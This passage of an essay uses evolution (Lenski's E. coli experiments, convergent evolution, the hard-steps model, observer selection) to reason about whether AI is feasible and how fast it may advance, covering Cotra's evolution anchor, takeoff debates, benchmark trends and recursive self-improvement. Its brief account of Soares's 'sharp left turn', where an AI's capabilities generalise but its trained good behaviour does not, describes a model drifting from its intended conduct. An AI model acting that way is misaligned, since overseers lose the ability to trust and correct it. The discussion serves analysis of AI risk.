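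Selection can remove some of these differences. After 2,000 generations, Travisano and colleagues took a clone from each population and switched its descendants from glucose to maltose, another sugar. Some initially did far better than others, but within 1,000 generations their fitness had become much more similar.

### How one population came to use citrate

The liquid also contains plenty of citrate, which many bacteria can eat. *E. coli* normally can't take it in when oxygen is present, a trait so consistent that microbiologists use it to help identify the species. The citrate in Lenski's flasks went unused for about 15 years, until some bacteria in one population began to eat it after more than 31,000 generations. They were bad at it at first, but better citrate users spread soon after generation 33,000, and the population grew several times larger. None of the other eleven populations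 had done the same by 2018.

The ability might have come from a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any of the populations at any time, or earlier mutations in this population might have made the change possible. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) tested the two explanations with the frozen samples. If one rare mutation was enough, bacteria revived from early samples should evolve the ability as readily as bacteria from later ones. The researchers restarted evolution from 16 points in the population's history, thousands of times in all, and the ability evolved again only in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later.

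Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 clones from the first 15,000 generations. If an average of one in 2.8 trillion ancestral cells could use citrate, he would have had a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one (1 − e^(−3)).

Blount also sequenced DNA and worked out what had happened. *E. coli* already had a gene for bringing citrate into the cell, but it was inactive when oxygen was present. A copying accident duplicated a stretch of DNA and put the gene next to a switch that works in oxygen. According to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli*, this change was useful at least partly because the lineage had already become better at eating acetate, a waste product of glucose.

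Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, investigated why the ability to use citrate took so long to evolve. They found that it would have been slightly useful to the original ancestor. But in the early generations, mutations that improved growth on glucose brought much larger advantages, so a rare citrate user would have been outcompeted. These mutations then made using citrate harmful for a while, until later mutations made it slightly useful again. By then, large improvements had become rare, and the weak citrate users survived long enough to get better at using it.

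In The Scientist's *Evolution loves history* (2008), Lenski described the replays as perhaps the most rigorous demonstration of historical contingency. The earlier mutations were needed but didn't guarantee the result, so the outcome was contingent in Beatty's full sense. However, the experiment doesn't show that the other populations would never reach the same result. One success in roughly 750,000 generations across all twelve populations suggests an average wait of about 300 years per population at the laboratory's pace. That estimate is very loose because it rests on a single event, but a few centuries is very short compared with the history of life, and there are vastly more bacteria outside the laboratory.

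The result also depends on how strongly researchers select for the ability. Another research group later obtained more citrate users from *E. coli* by selecting for them intensely over a long period. People can therefore sometimes deliberately produce an outcome that would rarely happen by accident.

### What the replays show together

Blount and colleagues reviewed 51 evolution experiments on 17 species. Populations that start out alike and live in the same conditions usually change in similar ways, at least in overall fitness and in which genes mutate. The longer two populations have evolved separately, and the more their surroundings have differed, the less likely selection is to make them similar again.

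*Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* reports both extreme parallelism and frequent contingency in the same experiment. Contingency here means that some mutations help only after certain others have occurred. If those required mutations nearly always occur first, nearly every population will take the same path.

Comparisons between wild species support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. The *Anolis* lizards were close relatives to begin with, whereas woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, are not. Both live by digging grubs out of wood, the woodpecker with a beak and a long bristly tongue, and the aye-aye with chisel-like teeth and a long thin finger. New Zealand had no native land mammals apart from bats, and its birds evolved into moas, flightless parrots and giant eagles rather than anything much like mammals.

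Blount and colleagues also point out that lists of convergent evolution leave out the cases where it didn't happen. Sabre teeth evolved at least five times among mammals, but nobody knows how many other predators could have benefited from them but never evolved them. One could compile an equally long list of animals with no counterpart, such as the platypus, the chameleon and the elephant. Blount and colleagues put hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, on this list.

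Whether evolution would produce intelligence again therefore depends on where it restarts. The experiments give some reason to expect similar results if it restarted with apes already living in Africa, but very little reason if it restarted with the first cells.

### Intelligence outside the human line

Other intelligent animals are better evidence than bacteria about replays of evolution that start partway through. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gives several examples from lineages that split from ours long ago.

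| Animals | Last common ancestor with humans | Some of their abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual communication, tool use |
| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Making tools, deceiving rivals about hidden food |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, sense of number, recognising themselves in mirrors |
| Chimpanzees | About 6 million years ago | Tool use, following another's gaze |

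The ancestor we share with octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles have. Without training, a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Chimpanzees are the most like us, but are the weakest evidence of convergence because they probably inherited much of their intelligence from an ancestor we share.

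Blount and colleagues also list the octopus and the elephant as unique animals. Evolution has still produced fairly advanced cognition several times, starting from simple nervous systems. Nothing else is built like an octopus, but other animals also remember and solve problems.

But all of these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to eyes, which evolved in many lineages but always use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. Intelligence in all of the worm-like ancestor's descendants could likewise depend on some obscure feature that it evolved through extraordinary luck.

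We don't know whether a crow's or an octopus's brain could evolve human abilities. It might not, just as chess programs beat every human player but would never become able to write a letter by getting better at chess. We can infer little either way from the lack of a second technological species, because humans occupied the niche and have driven many species to extinction. Whichever species developed technology first might have prevented others from doing so.

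### The hard-steps model

The physicist Brandon Carter tried in 1983 to estimate from timing alone how likely human intelligence was. Evolution took about 4 billion years to produce people, which is within a factor of about two of the total time the sun will keep Earth habitable. Carter saw no reason for these two periods to be similar, since one depends on biology and the other on nuclear physics.

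Carter concluded that intelligence would usually take far longer to evolve than any planet has. If it usually evolved much faster than it did on Earth, we should expect to live on a much younger planet. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be a strange coincidence. On his account, only the luckiest planets produce observers, and they tend to do so late. He attributed the delay to a few "hard steps", each of which would take longer, on average, than the time available.

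Suppose that a planet is habitable for a period T and that n hard steps must happen in order. Let the chance of each step per year, once the previous one has happened, be λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The probability density of completing the steps at particular times t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ is approximately

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ,

because each chance is so small that the time spent waiting hardly changes the result. The times themselves don't appear in the product. Among planets that succeed, every possible set of times is therefore about equally likely, as if someone had thrown n darts at random at a line of length T. The darts cut the line into n + 1 pieces, and no piece has any reason to be longer than another. On average, then, the steps are

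T / (n + 1)

apart, with an equal period before the first step and after the last.

On planets that complete five hard steps within 6 billion years, the steps occur on average after 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 billion years, which leaves another billion before the planet becomes uninhabitable. The chance that a planet completes all five is about λ₁λ₂λ₃λ₄λ₅ × T⁵/120, where each λ is the rate of one step and T is the time available. If each step would take 60 billion years on average, roughly one planet in 12 million succeeds. If one of the steps took a thousand times longer, roughly one in 12 billion would succeed, but the average spacing on those planets would be the same.

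The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with a person who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Most attempts fail, but in the rare successes the three hardest locks each take roughly a quarter of an hour. Someone who hears only about the successes can't tell which of those three was hardest.

The time left at the end therefore gives a clue to the number of hard steps. Carter first assumed that life on Earth could last until the sun leaves its stable phase, about 5 billion years from now, which suggested one or two steps. Later climate models shortened the remaining time to between 1 and 2 billion years, which suggests more steps. Carter's 2007 update is titled *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*

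The timing of our appearance also limits the likely number of hard steps. Among planets that produce intelligent life within the available time T, the chance of completing n hard steps by time t is (t/T)ⁿ. If people appeared 4.4 billion years into a 5.5-billion-year window, then with seven hard steps only 21 per cent of these planets would have produced intelligence so early (0.8⁷). With a hundred hard steps, only about two in ten billion would have. So the model allows each step to be extremely hard but makes a long series of such steps very unlikely.

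### Did evolution have to wait for oxygen?

Carter wrote that it was hard to think of any reason why our arrival should have been greatly delayed. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason, which is that people couldn't have breathed the air for most of Earth's history.

Mills and colleagues take the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average about 840 million years and differ by no more than a factor of three. This spacing seems to fit the model well, but very uneven spacing would have fitted too. With n = 5 and T = 6 billion years, the standard deviation of a gap is about 850 million years, nearly as large as the mean gap the model predicts.

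People usually treat these steps as improbable because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues point out that other occurrences may have left no trace. For example, the ancestor of plants gained the ability to photosynthesise by taking in a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same around 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know about it.

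The first lineage to take an evolutionary step may also have stopped others from taking it. Early oxygen producers could have outcompeted any later ones that were still evolving the chemistry. Once oxygen filled the air, it destroyed the conditions in which life had begun, so life couldn't easily begin again. Human intelligence may be similar. Mills and colleagues cite a comparative study that found no higher mental ability in humans without some precursor in other animals. They suggest that several hominin species may have been on the way to human-like intelligence before ours displaced them.

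Oxygen could then explain the dates. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need air with at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen, and an open fire needs about 88 per cent. The atmosphere reliably reached these levels only about 400 million years ago, 91 per cent of the way through Earth's history to date. On this account, people arrived fairly soon after the planet became habitable for them.

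Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and it can still be defended. A lack of oxygen explains why people couldn't have appeared earlier, but not why they appeared at all. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years, the period with enough oxygen will last about 1.4 billion years, and people arrived 400 million years into it. If that period contained one hard step, the chance of completing it so early would be about 29 per cent, so the timing is consistent with either one hard step or none. Intelligence may also be improbable for geological rather than biological reasons, since oxygen might build up too slowly on most planets. Mills and colleagues acknowledge this, though they argue that oxygen would probably have built up on Earth eventually once photosynthesis had begun producing it.

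Biologists haven't agreed on the candidates either. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) focuses on the genetic code and symbolic language, which is close to the pair that Carter proposed in 1983. Before biologists agree, telescopes may show whether oxygen is common in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets. If it is, neither the origin of life nor photosynthesis can be very hard, but we still wouldn't know how often animals become intelligent.

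### Why our own existence is poor evidence

Intelligence could be very improbable even though it evolved on the only planet we have examined closely. Bostrom (2004) explains why in *The Future of Human Evolution*. Suppose that life dies out on 99.9 per cent of planets before it produces intelligent observers. Every observer will still live on one of the other planets and will find an unbroken record of evolutionary success in its past. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers exist only where certain events have happened.

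Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. One person learns that she is in room 7 and wonders how the coin landed.

Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were randomly selected from all the people who exist. Heads guarantees her a number no higher than 10, while tails gives her only a 1 per cent chance of one that low. She should therefore think heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, her existence is also evidence that there are many people. Before she looks at her number, she should think tails 100 times as likely as heads, since tails creates 100 times as many people. Seeing the number then cancels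 this out, leaving her with even odds.

The choice between the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions greatly affects what our existence tells us about how easily intelligence evolves. Shulman and Bostrom compare a world in which most planets with life produce human-level intelligence with one in which only 1 in 10^1000 does. Under the self-sampling assumption, our existence doesn't favour either world, because every observer in both comes from a planet that produced intelligence. Under the self-indication assumption, the first world becomes about 10^1000 times as likely relative to the second, because it contains far more observers like us, and no fossil or experiment could outweigh that. The self-indication assumption also implies that anyone who thinks there is even a tiny chance of infinitely many observers should become certain that they exist, which many people take as a reason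 to reject the assumption.

Anyone who rejects it has to look for evidence that the selection effect can't have produced. Observers will always find intelligence in their own ancestry, but the selection effect doesn't require octopuses or crows to be intelligent too. If complex learning were extremely hard to evolve from a simple nervous system, we should expect to see it only in our own line. Convergence since the first nervous systems is therefore evidence that this step is not extremely hard, despite the doubts about what the animals share.

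Timing provides some evidence too. If the evolution of people was the last of five hard steps, the other four would have fallen at random over the previous 4.5 billion years or so. The chance that any of them fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 0.5 per cent (4 × 6/4,500). So the path from an ape to a person probably included at most one extremely lucky step, though one would be enough to make human intelligence very rare. The evidence also can't rule out extraordinary luck in the origin of life, complex cells or neurons.

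### What engineers can take from this

The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have both argued from evolution that human-level AI is feasible. Shulman and Bostrom break the argument into steps: evolution produced human intelligence, so doing so can't have been extremely hard for evolution; it therefore isn't extremely hard for engineers either, so they will probably do it before long. The selection effect undermines the first inference. Convergence and timing restore some of its support, mostly for the period after nervous systems appeared.

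That is the period engineers care about most. Four of the five candidate hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis, complex cells, and animals, and a designer with electricity and computer chips can skip all of them. If only those steps were unlikely, intelligence could be extremely rare in the universe and still be fairly easy to build. An unlikely step in the evolution of neurons or the human brain would be a bigger obstacle, but even that might not stop engineers, because they have working brains to study.

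Finding a rare design by blind search is much harder than copying one. Lenski's bacteria took more than 31,000 generations to evolve the ability to use citrate when oxygen is present, but a geneticist who knows which piece of DNA to move can give the ancestor that ability directly. If only 1 planet in 10^1000 produced human-level intelligence, simulating evolution on one planet after another would be hopeless, however little computation each simulation took. Researchers could still study the brain, because the low odds of its evolving don't make its workings harder to understand.

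Engineers took the idea of many simple units with adjustable connections from brains, but artificial neural networks leave out most of what real neurons do. Language models also learn from text, which lets them imitate what brains produce without reproducing how brains produce it. Shulman and Bostrom warn that simple models of neurons might miss something subtle but important. When they wrote this in 2012, the year of AlexNet, evolution was some of the best evidence available about whether AI could work. The performance of AI systems since then is more direct evidence, and it doesn't depend on how likely human intelligence was to evolve.

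The argument is also little help in predicting which approach will work. Shulman and Bostrom note that an early kind of nervous system might have spread everywhere and blocked a better kind from evolving. They think AI researchers could get stuck in a similar dead end, but would find it easier to escape because they can deliberately try something different. Lock-in could still make switching approaches expensive.

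An accident can make later events very likely, as it did with the goatsbeards. Even if Gould was right that human intelligence was an accident, it could have made AI very likely, because people who can build computers have strong reasons to make them do more of their thinking.

Even if Conway Morris is right, AI need not think as people do. Woodpeckers and aye-ayes both extract grubs from wood, but they use entirely different body parts to do it. An AI could likewise do the same work as a person by a very different method, and its behaviour could then differ from a person's in situations where nobody has compared them.

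## What evolution says about the timing and pace of AI

Evolution needed a certain amount of time and nervous tissue to produce human intelligence, however likely that outcome was. Some forecasters have tried to use that amount to estimate when AI will arrive. Other writers point to the short time between apes and people, and expect AI to make a similar leap.

### The evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a long draft report on when AI might transform the world economy. She thought the date would depend on how much computation it would take to train such an AI and how much people could afford. Computation is usually measured in FLOP, which are single operations such as multiplying two numbers. Nobody had trained an AI of this kind, so she used biology to make six estimates of how many FLOP training one would take.

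The largest estimate, the evolution anchor, assumes that AI researchers' methods are about as efficient as natural selection. Training would then take as much computation as all animals' nervous systems performed between the first neurons and modern humans. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes Cotra's calculation, which multiplies the length of that period by the amount of computation happening at any moment.

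Nervous systems have existed for about 600 million years, or 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which Cotra rounded to 10^16. For the computation per second she used nematodes, which are tiny worms, because the typical ancestor over the whole period was probably tiny too. About 10^21 nematodes are alive at any time, and each one's nervous system does the equivalent of perhaps 10^4 FLOP per second, or roughly one for each connection between its neurons. Together these give

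10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP.

The factors are rough but reasonable. Estimates of the nematode population run from 10^20 to 10^22, which could change the result tenfold in either direction. Leaving out large brains makes little difference. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP per second each come to 7 × 10^24, slightly less than the worms' 10^25, and there were no people for nearly all of the period. The figure for each worm is the least certain, since nobody knows how many computer operations it takes to reproduce a connection between neurons.

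As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run was about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. Cotra's evolution anchor is 200 trillion times larger. At the rate she assumes, the world's nematodes would perform as much computation in 50 seconds as Grok 4's training required.

Cotra gave this hypothesis a probability of only 10 per cent. She thought it about 90 per cent likely that this much computation or less would be enough with the methods of 2020, so the anchor served mainly as a rough upper limit. According to *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, the anchor assumes that most of the computation needed for intelligence goes into arriving at the brain's initial structure and way of learning. Another of her anchors assumes that most of it goes into the learning itself, and counts only the computation one brain performs while growing up. A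 brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, performs 10^24 FLOP. The two anchors differ by a factor of 10^17. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview with the podcast AXRP, Cotra said her combined estimate spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

### Why the anchor could be far too high or too low

Evolution was not directed at intelligence. Selection favoured nematodes that found food and mates, and nearly all of the 10^41 FLOP took place in animals whose descendants stayed simple. The number of worms depended on their food supply, and a breeder selecting for intelligence could have used far fewer animals. Evolution also loses many useful mutations to chance, whereas gradient descent corrects every weight at every step. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II with about 10^23 FLOP of training, which on Cotra's figures equals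 a hundredth of a second of evolution.

The anchor may also be too low. Observers exist only where evolution produced intelligence, so 10^41 FLOP covers one successful run and leaves out any planets where intelligence never evolved. Sempere objects that the calculation includes neurons but not their surroundings. What a neuron does depends on what the animal senses, so rerunning evolution on a computer would require simulating a world as well.

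How much this adds depends on how detailed the world has to be and how many animals share it. Sempere estimates that running the video game Minecraft takes about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second. If every worm needed its own world of that complexity, the total would rise 50-million-fold, to 5 × 10^48 FLOP. But if more than 50 million worms could share each world, simulating the worlds would take less computation than simulating the neurons. One reader of Sempere's post suggested that an AI might learn enough by playing fairly simple games for a very long time. The omission would then matter little, but nobody knows how simple a world can be and still produce intelligence.

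### How the forecast fared

Cotra's combined forecast put human-level AI in the 2050s, which most forecasters now consider much too late. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, traces the error to her assumptions about how fast AI would improve, not to the biology. Cotra expected effective compute, which is the computation available multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms using it, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. (Alexander gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's figure was 10^41.)

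Most of the difference came from algorithms. Cotra expected their efficiency to grow by about 30 per cent a year, while Epoch AI's later figures imply that it tripled each year. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years. But matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and algorithms improved faster on hard ones. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on this part of the model than on any other.

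A simple calculation shows how much more the growth rate matters than the anchor. The training of GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP, which left 18 orders of magnitude to go. At 3.6-fold a year, closing that gap takes 32 years. At 10.7-fold it takes about 17 and a half. Making the anchor a thousand times larger would add only three years at the faster rate. (Neither rate is likely to last that long, since budgets can't keep multiplying, and Cotra expected algorithms to save at most about five orders of magnitude on this anchor.)

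In 2020, Cotra's evolution anchor, an estimate of the computation evolution used to produce human intelligence, helped show that AI was probably achievable with a large but finite amount of computation. It is much less useful now. AI systems have learned to write software and prove theorems with less than a trillionth of the computation evolution used, so evolution's total is no guide to what those skills require. The anchor could still matter if today's methods lack an ability that is as hard to find as evolution's record suggests. Cotra's main candidate was learning an unfamiliar job as quickly as a person does.

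### What "sudden" means in the fossil record

Biologists have argued about the pace of change for much longer than AI forecasters have. In 1972 the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed punctuated equilibrium, in which species stay stable for long periods and change in short bursts, to explain why fossils show so few intermediate forms between species. Darwin had attributed this to gaps in the fossil record, but Eldredge and Gould thought the pattern was mostly real. On their account, a new species usually forms in a small, isolated population, where changes can spread quickly. Small populations leave few fossils, so by the time the new species is common enough to leave many, it has already changed and seems to appear suddenly.

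A change that looks "sudden" in the fossil record can take thousands of years, because a single layer of rock can contain the remains of ten thousand years. Suppose an animal breeds once a year and each generation is 0.1 per cent heavier than the last. Nobody watching would notice the change, but the animal doubles in weight in about 700 generations and is more than seven times as heavy after 2,000. The small form may lie directly beneath the large one in the rock. Biologists still dispute how often evolution follows this pattern, but where it does, the change can be as gradual as Darwin thought.

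The public record of AI has a similar flaw. A model's weights change in tiny steps for months, but outsiders see only the finished version on the day of its release. If a company starts releasing models more often, its progress can seem to speed up even when it hasn't. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks for this by filling in the days between releases.

### From apes to people

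In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, used human evolution to argue that a few improvements might take AI from well below human ability to well above it. A human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure. The two lineages split 6 million years ago, which is only 1 per cent of the time since the first nervous systems. Yet humans can farm and travel to the moon, which chimpanzees can't do. If each gain in intelligence had required far more evolution than the one before, the most recent gains should have been the slowest. The argument is stronger for AI, he added, because an AI could use each improvement to find the next.

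In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly begin to work across many fields but the training that made it behave well fails to carry over. His analogy is human evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but still produced people who use contraception.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that evolution fitted chimpanzees to their way of life and was not optimising for technology. Nobody knows how good at engineering an animal with a chimpanzee-sized brain could have become if selection had favoured engineering for a million years. An ability can improve abruptly when selection first begins to favour it, but AI companies test for usefulness at every stage. Christiano therefore expected each powerful AI to follow a slightly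 worse one that was already making money. He called this a slow take-off, although his definition only requires the world economy to double within four years before it first doubles within one.

This reply holds as long as companies measure the abilities that matter. A language model learns mostly by predicting text, and its developers test it on tasks they have thought of. If an important ability barely affected the model's text prediction or test results until it was nearly complete, it could develop unnoticed, as our ancestors' talent for engineering did.

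Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) offers a different explanation of the human case. An animal's brain makes a vast number of small adjustments as it learns, but the animal passes on its genes and almost none of what it learned. Once our ancestors could teach one another, knowledge accumulated, and they advanced far faster than genes could change. Pope argues that AI development has no comparable loss of learning left to eliminate, because a network's weights keep what it learns and its training data already contain much of what people know.

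A simple model shows why teaching could have made such a difference. Suppose that each generation works out one unit of knowledge for itself and receives a share r of everything the previous generation knew. Its knowledge then settles at

1 / (1 − r).

Passing on half of what is known gives 2 units of knowledge, passing on 90 per cent gives 10, and passing on 99 per cent gives 100. A slightly better memory or richer language could multiply what a people knew without any large change in the brain.

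Pope says that AI already passes on nearly everything it learns. This is less true of what a model learns in use than of what it learns in training, because its weights normally stay fixed after release and it keeps only what somebody saves in notes or uses in later training. If developers found a way for millions of copies to learn from their work and share the results, AI might make a leap like the human one. Pope also accepts that progress could become very fast if AI took over AI research, though he doesn't think evolution is evidence that it will.

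Whether the rise of humans was sudden depends on what one measures. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about 3 million years, far too slowly for any generation to notice. But almost all the growth in population and in what people could build came in the past 12,000 years.

### Is AI progress smooth or abrupt?

Recent progress looks fairly regular on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on the index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem at length before answering. The best models without this feature had been improving by 6 points a year.

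The years before look more like punctuated equilibrium. The model that ended GPT-4's long lead scored only 126.5, against GPT-4's 126.2. The record then rose by 16 points in under ten months. (GPT-4's score is uncertain by four or five points either way, so the period of stability may be partly an illusion.)

Estimates of when AI progress sped up depend on the method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looks for a single bend in the curve and finds it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, when the rate of improvement rose by 90 per cent. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives the rates as about 8 points a year before the bend and 15 after. The April 2026 report instead fits one line to reasoning models and another to the rest, and finds a one-off jump followed by a trend two to three times as steep. Several other curves fit nearly as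 well, so the data show that progress accelerated but not what shape the acceleration took.

The same acceleration appeared in an index of mathematics tests and in METR's time horizons (discussed below), but not in WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted the WeirdML results best, though the data included only about a year of models from before the change. Epoch AI points out that the measures that sped up mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers automatically. These skills are therefore easy to train for, and others may not have improved as much.

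Progress on ARC-AGI-3 has been far more dramatic. This test puts a model into unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve, and leaves it to work out what to do. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a best score of 0.5 per cent when the test came out in March 2026. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model of that name scored 30.2 per cent in July, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 62.7 per cent for Astra on 3 September. Astra also scored 99.9 per cent that day, but with different supporting software that helped it manage its memory using features OpenAI had designed. Only the 62.7 per cent score is comparable with the earlier ones.

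On the other index, however, Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the model 167 points, less than two above the linear trend of earlier reasoning models. Astra was therefore roughly on trend by this index, but twice as good as any earlier model by the first.

The formula behind Epoch AI's mathematics index helps to explain how this can happen. It assumes that a model of ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

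1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Take a test on which every question has a difficulty of 160 and an a of 0.5. A model with an ability of 150 gets less than 1 per cent right, one at 155 gets 8 per cent, and one at 165 gets 92 per cent. If ability rises by a steady 14 points a year, the score goes from 8 to 92 per cent in under nine months. A test with questions of very different difficulty would show a gentler rise. An index that combines many tests smooths out most of these surges, which is part of the reason its line is so straight.

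Even the date of the surge on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the scale. The score rose 30 percentage points from March to July and 33 from July to September. But the ratio of success to failure rose about 86-fold in the first period and only fourfold in the second, so on that scale most of the surge came before Astra.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, uses a measure that is easier to interpret. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 for GPT-5 and 320 for Claude Opus 4.5. (A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth.) Growth has been roughly exponential, and faster since about 2024. The horizon doubled about every seven months over the whole period since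 2019, but about every three months since 2024.

That measure has nearly reached its limit. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, but in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) it warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. Its chart therefore can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed since then. METR's tasks are also mostly in software, and half of the attempts at that length fail, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do two days of any job.

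The smooth measures are more useful for forecasting general progress, and they provide little evidence that AI has already made a leap like the one from apes to people. The abrupt measures may matter more for safety, because a laboratory that tracks only the index could miss a dangerous skill that is about to go from rare to routine.

### Does AI research feed on itself?

People never used their larger brains to redesign the genes that built them, so the comparison with apes can't show what happens when AI improves AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses economics to examine whether progress could keep accelerating without any growth in the number of researchers or the supply of chips, which it calls self-sustaining acceleration. Full automation of research wouldn't guarantee it, because each new idea might be harder to find than the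 last.

In their loop, more research effort makes algorithms more efficient, which makes AI more capable, which in turn adds to research effort. Acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of these three links multiply to more than 1.

Cunningham and colleagues set the first link at 1, because they estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. For the second, judging by past models, making training 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third link therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

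Hardly anyone has measured the third link directly. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In a 2026 Anthropic survey, staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. The index rose by 16 points between 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which implies a productivity gain of about 9 per cent a point (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09). Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, because staff tend to overestimate their gains and research needs more than labour. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

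A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9 per cent a point, the three links multiply to about 0.56. If that product stayed constant, progress would eventually settle at 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the rate that people and chips would produce without AI's help. The same formula applies to knowledge passed between generations, and in both cases the result rises steeply as the product nears 1. At 0.9, progress would be ten times as fast as without AI's help.

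The conclusion that the loop is below the threshold is fragile because it depends on the rate of algorithmic progress, the same quantity that made Cotra's forecast wrong. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the figure at about six. If research effort still triples each year, the threshold changes as follows.

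| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 6-fold | 9.4% |
| 10-fold | 7.3% |

If the staff's fourfold gain were accurate, the loop would fall just short of the threshold in the second row and pass it in the third. A twofold gain would be about 4 per cent a point and fall short in every row. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold further. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

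The 9 per cent figure is also an average over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight, the rate over those eight would be 17 per cent per point, above the highest threshold in the table.

A shortage of chips could also weaken the loop as it speeds up. By one estimate, OpenAI spent about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other work that never went into a released model. If AI proposes ideas faster than the chips can test them, better AI will add less and less to progress. Some new algorithms also bring large gains only in very large training runs, which need more chips. But more capable AI earns money that companies can spend on chips and data, which is a second, slower way for AI to speed up its own development.

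Cunningham and colleagues think temporary "growth spurts" are likely, because AI will be better at improving some parts of its own training than others. Suppose training has two necessary parts that cost the same, and AI can make only one of them more efficient. The total cost would fall quickly at first, but only by half even if that part became free. Progress would then slow until AI learned to improve the other part. The result would look a lot like punctuated equilibrium, though a bottleneck would cause it rather than an isolated population.

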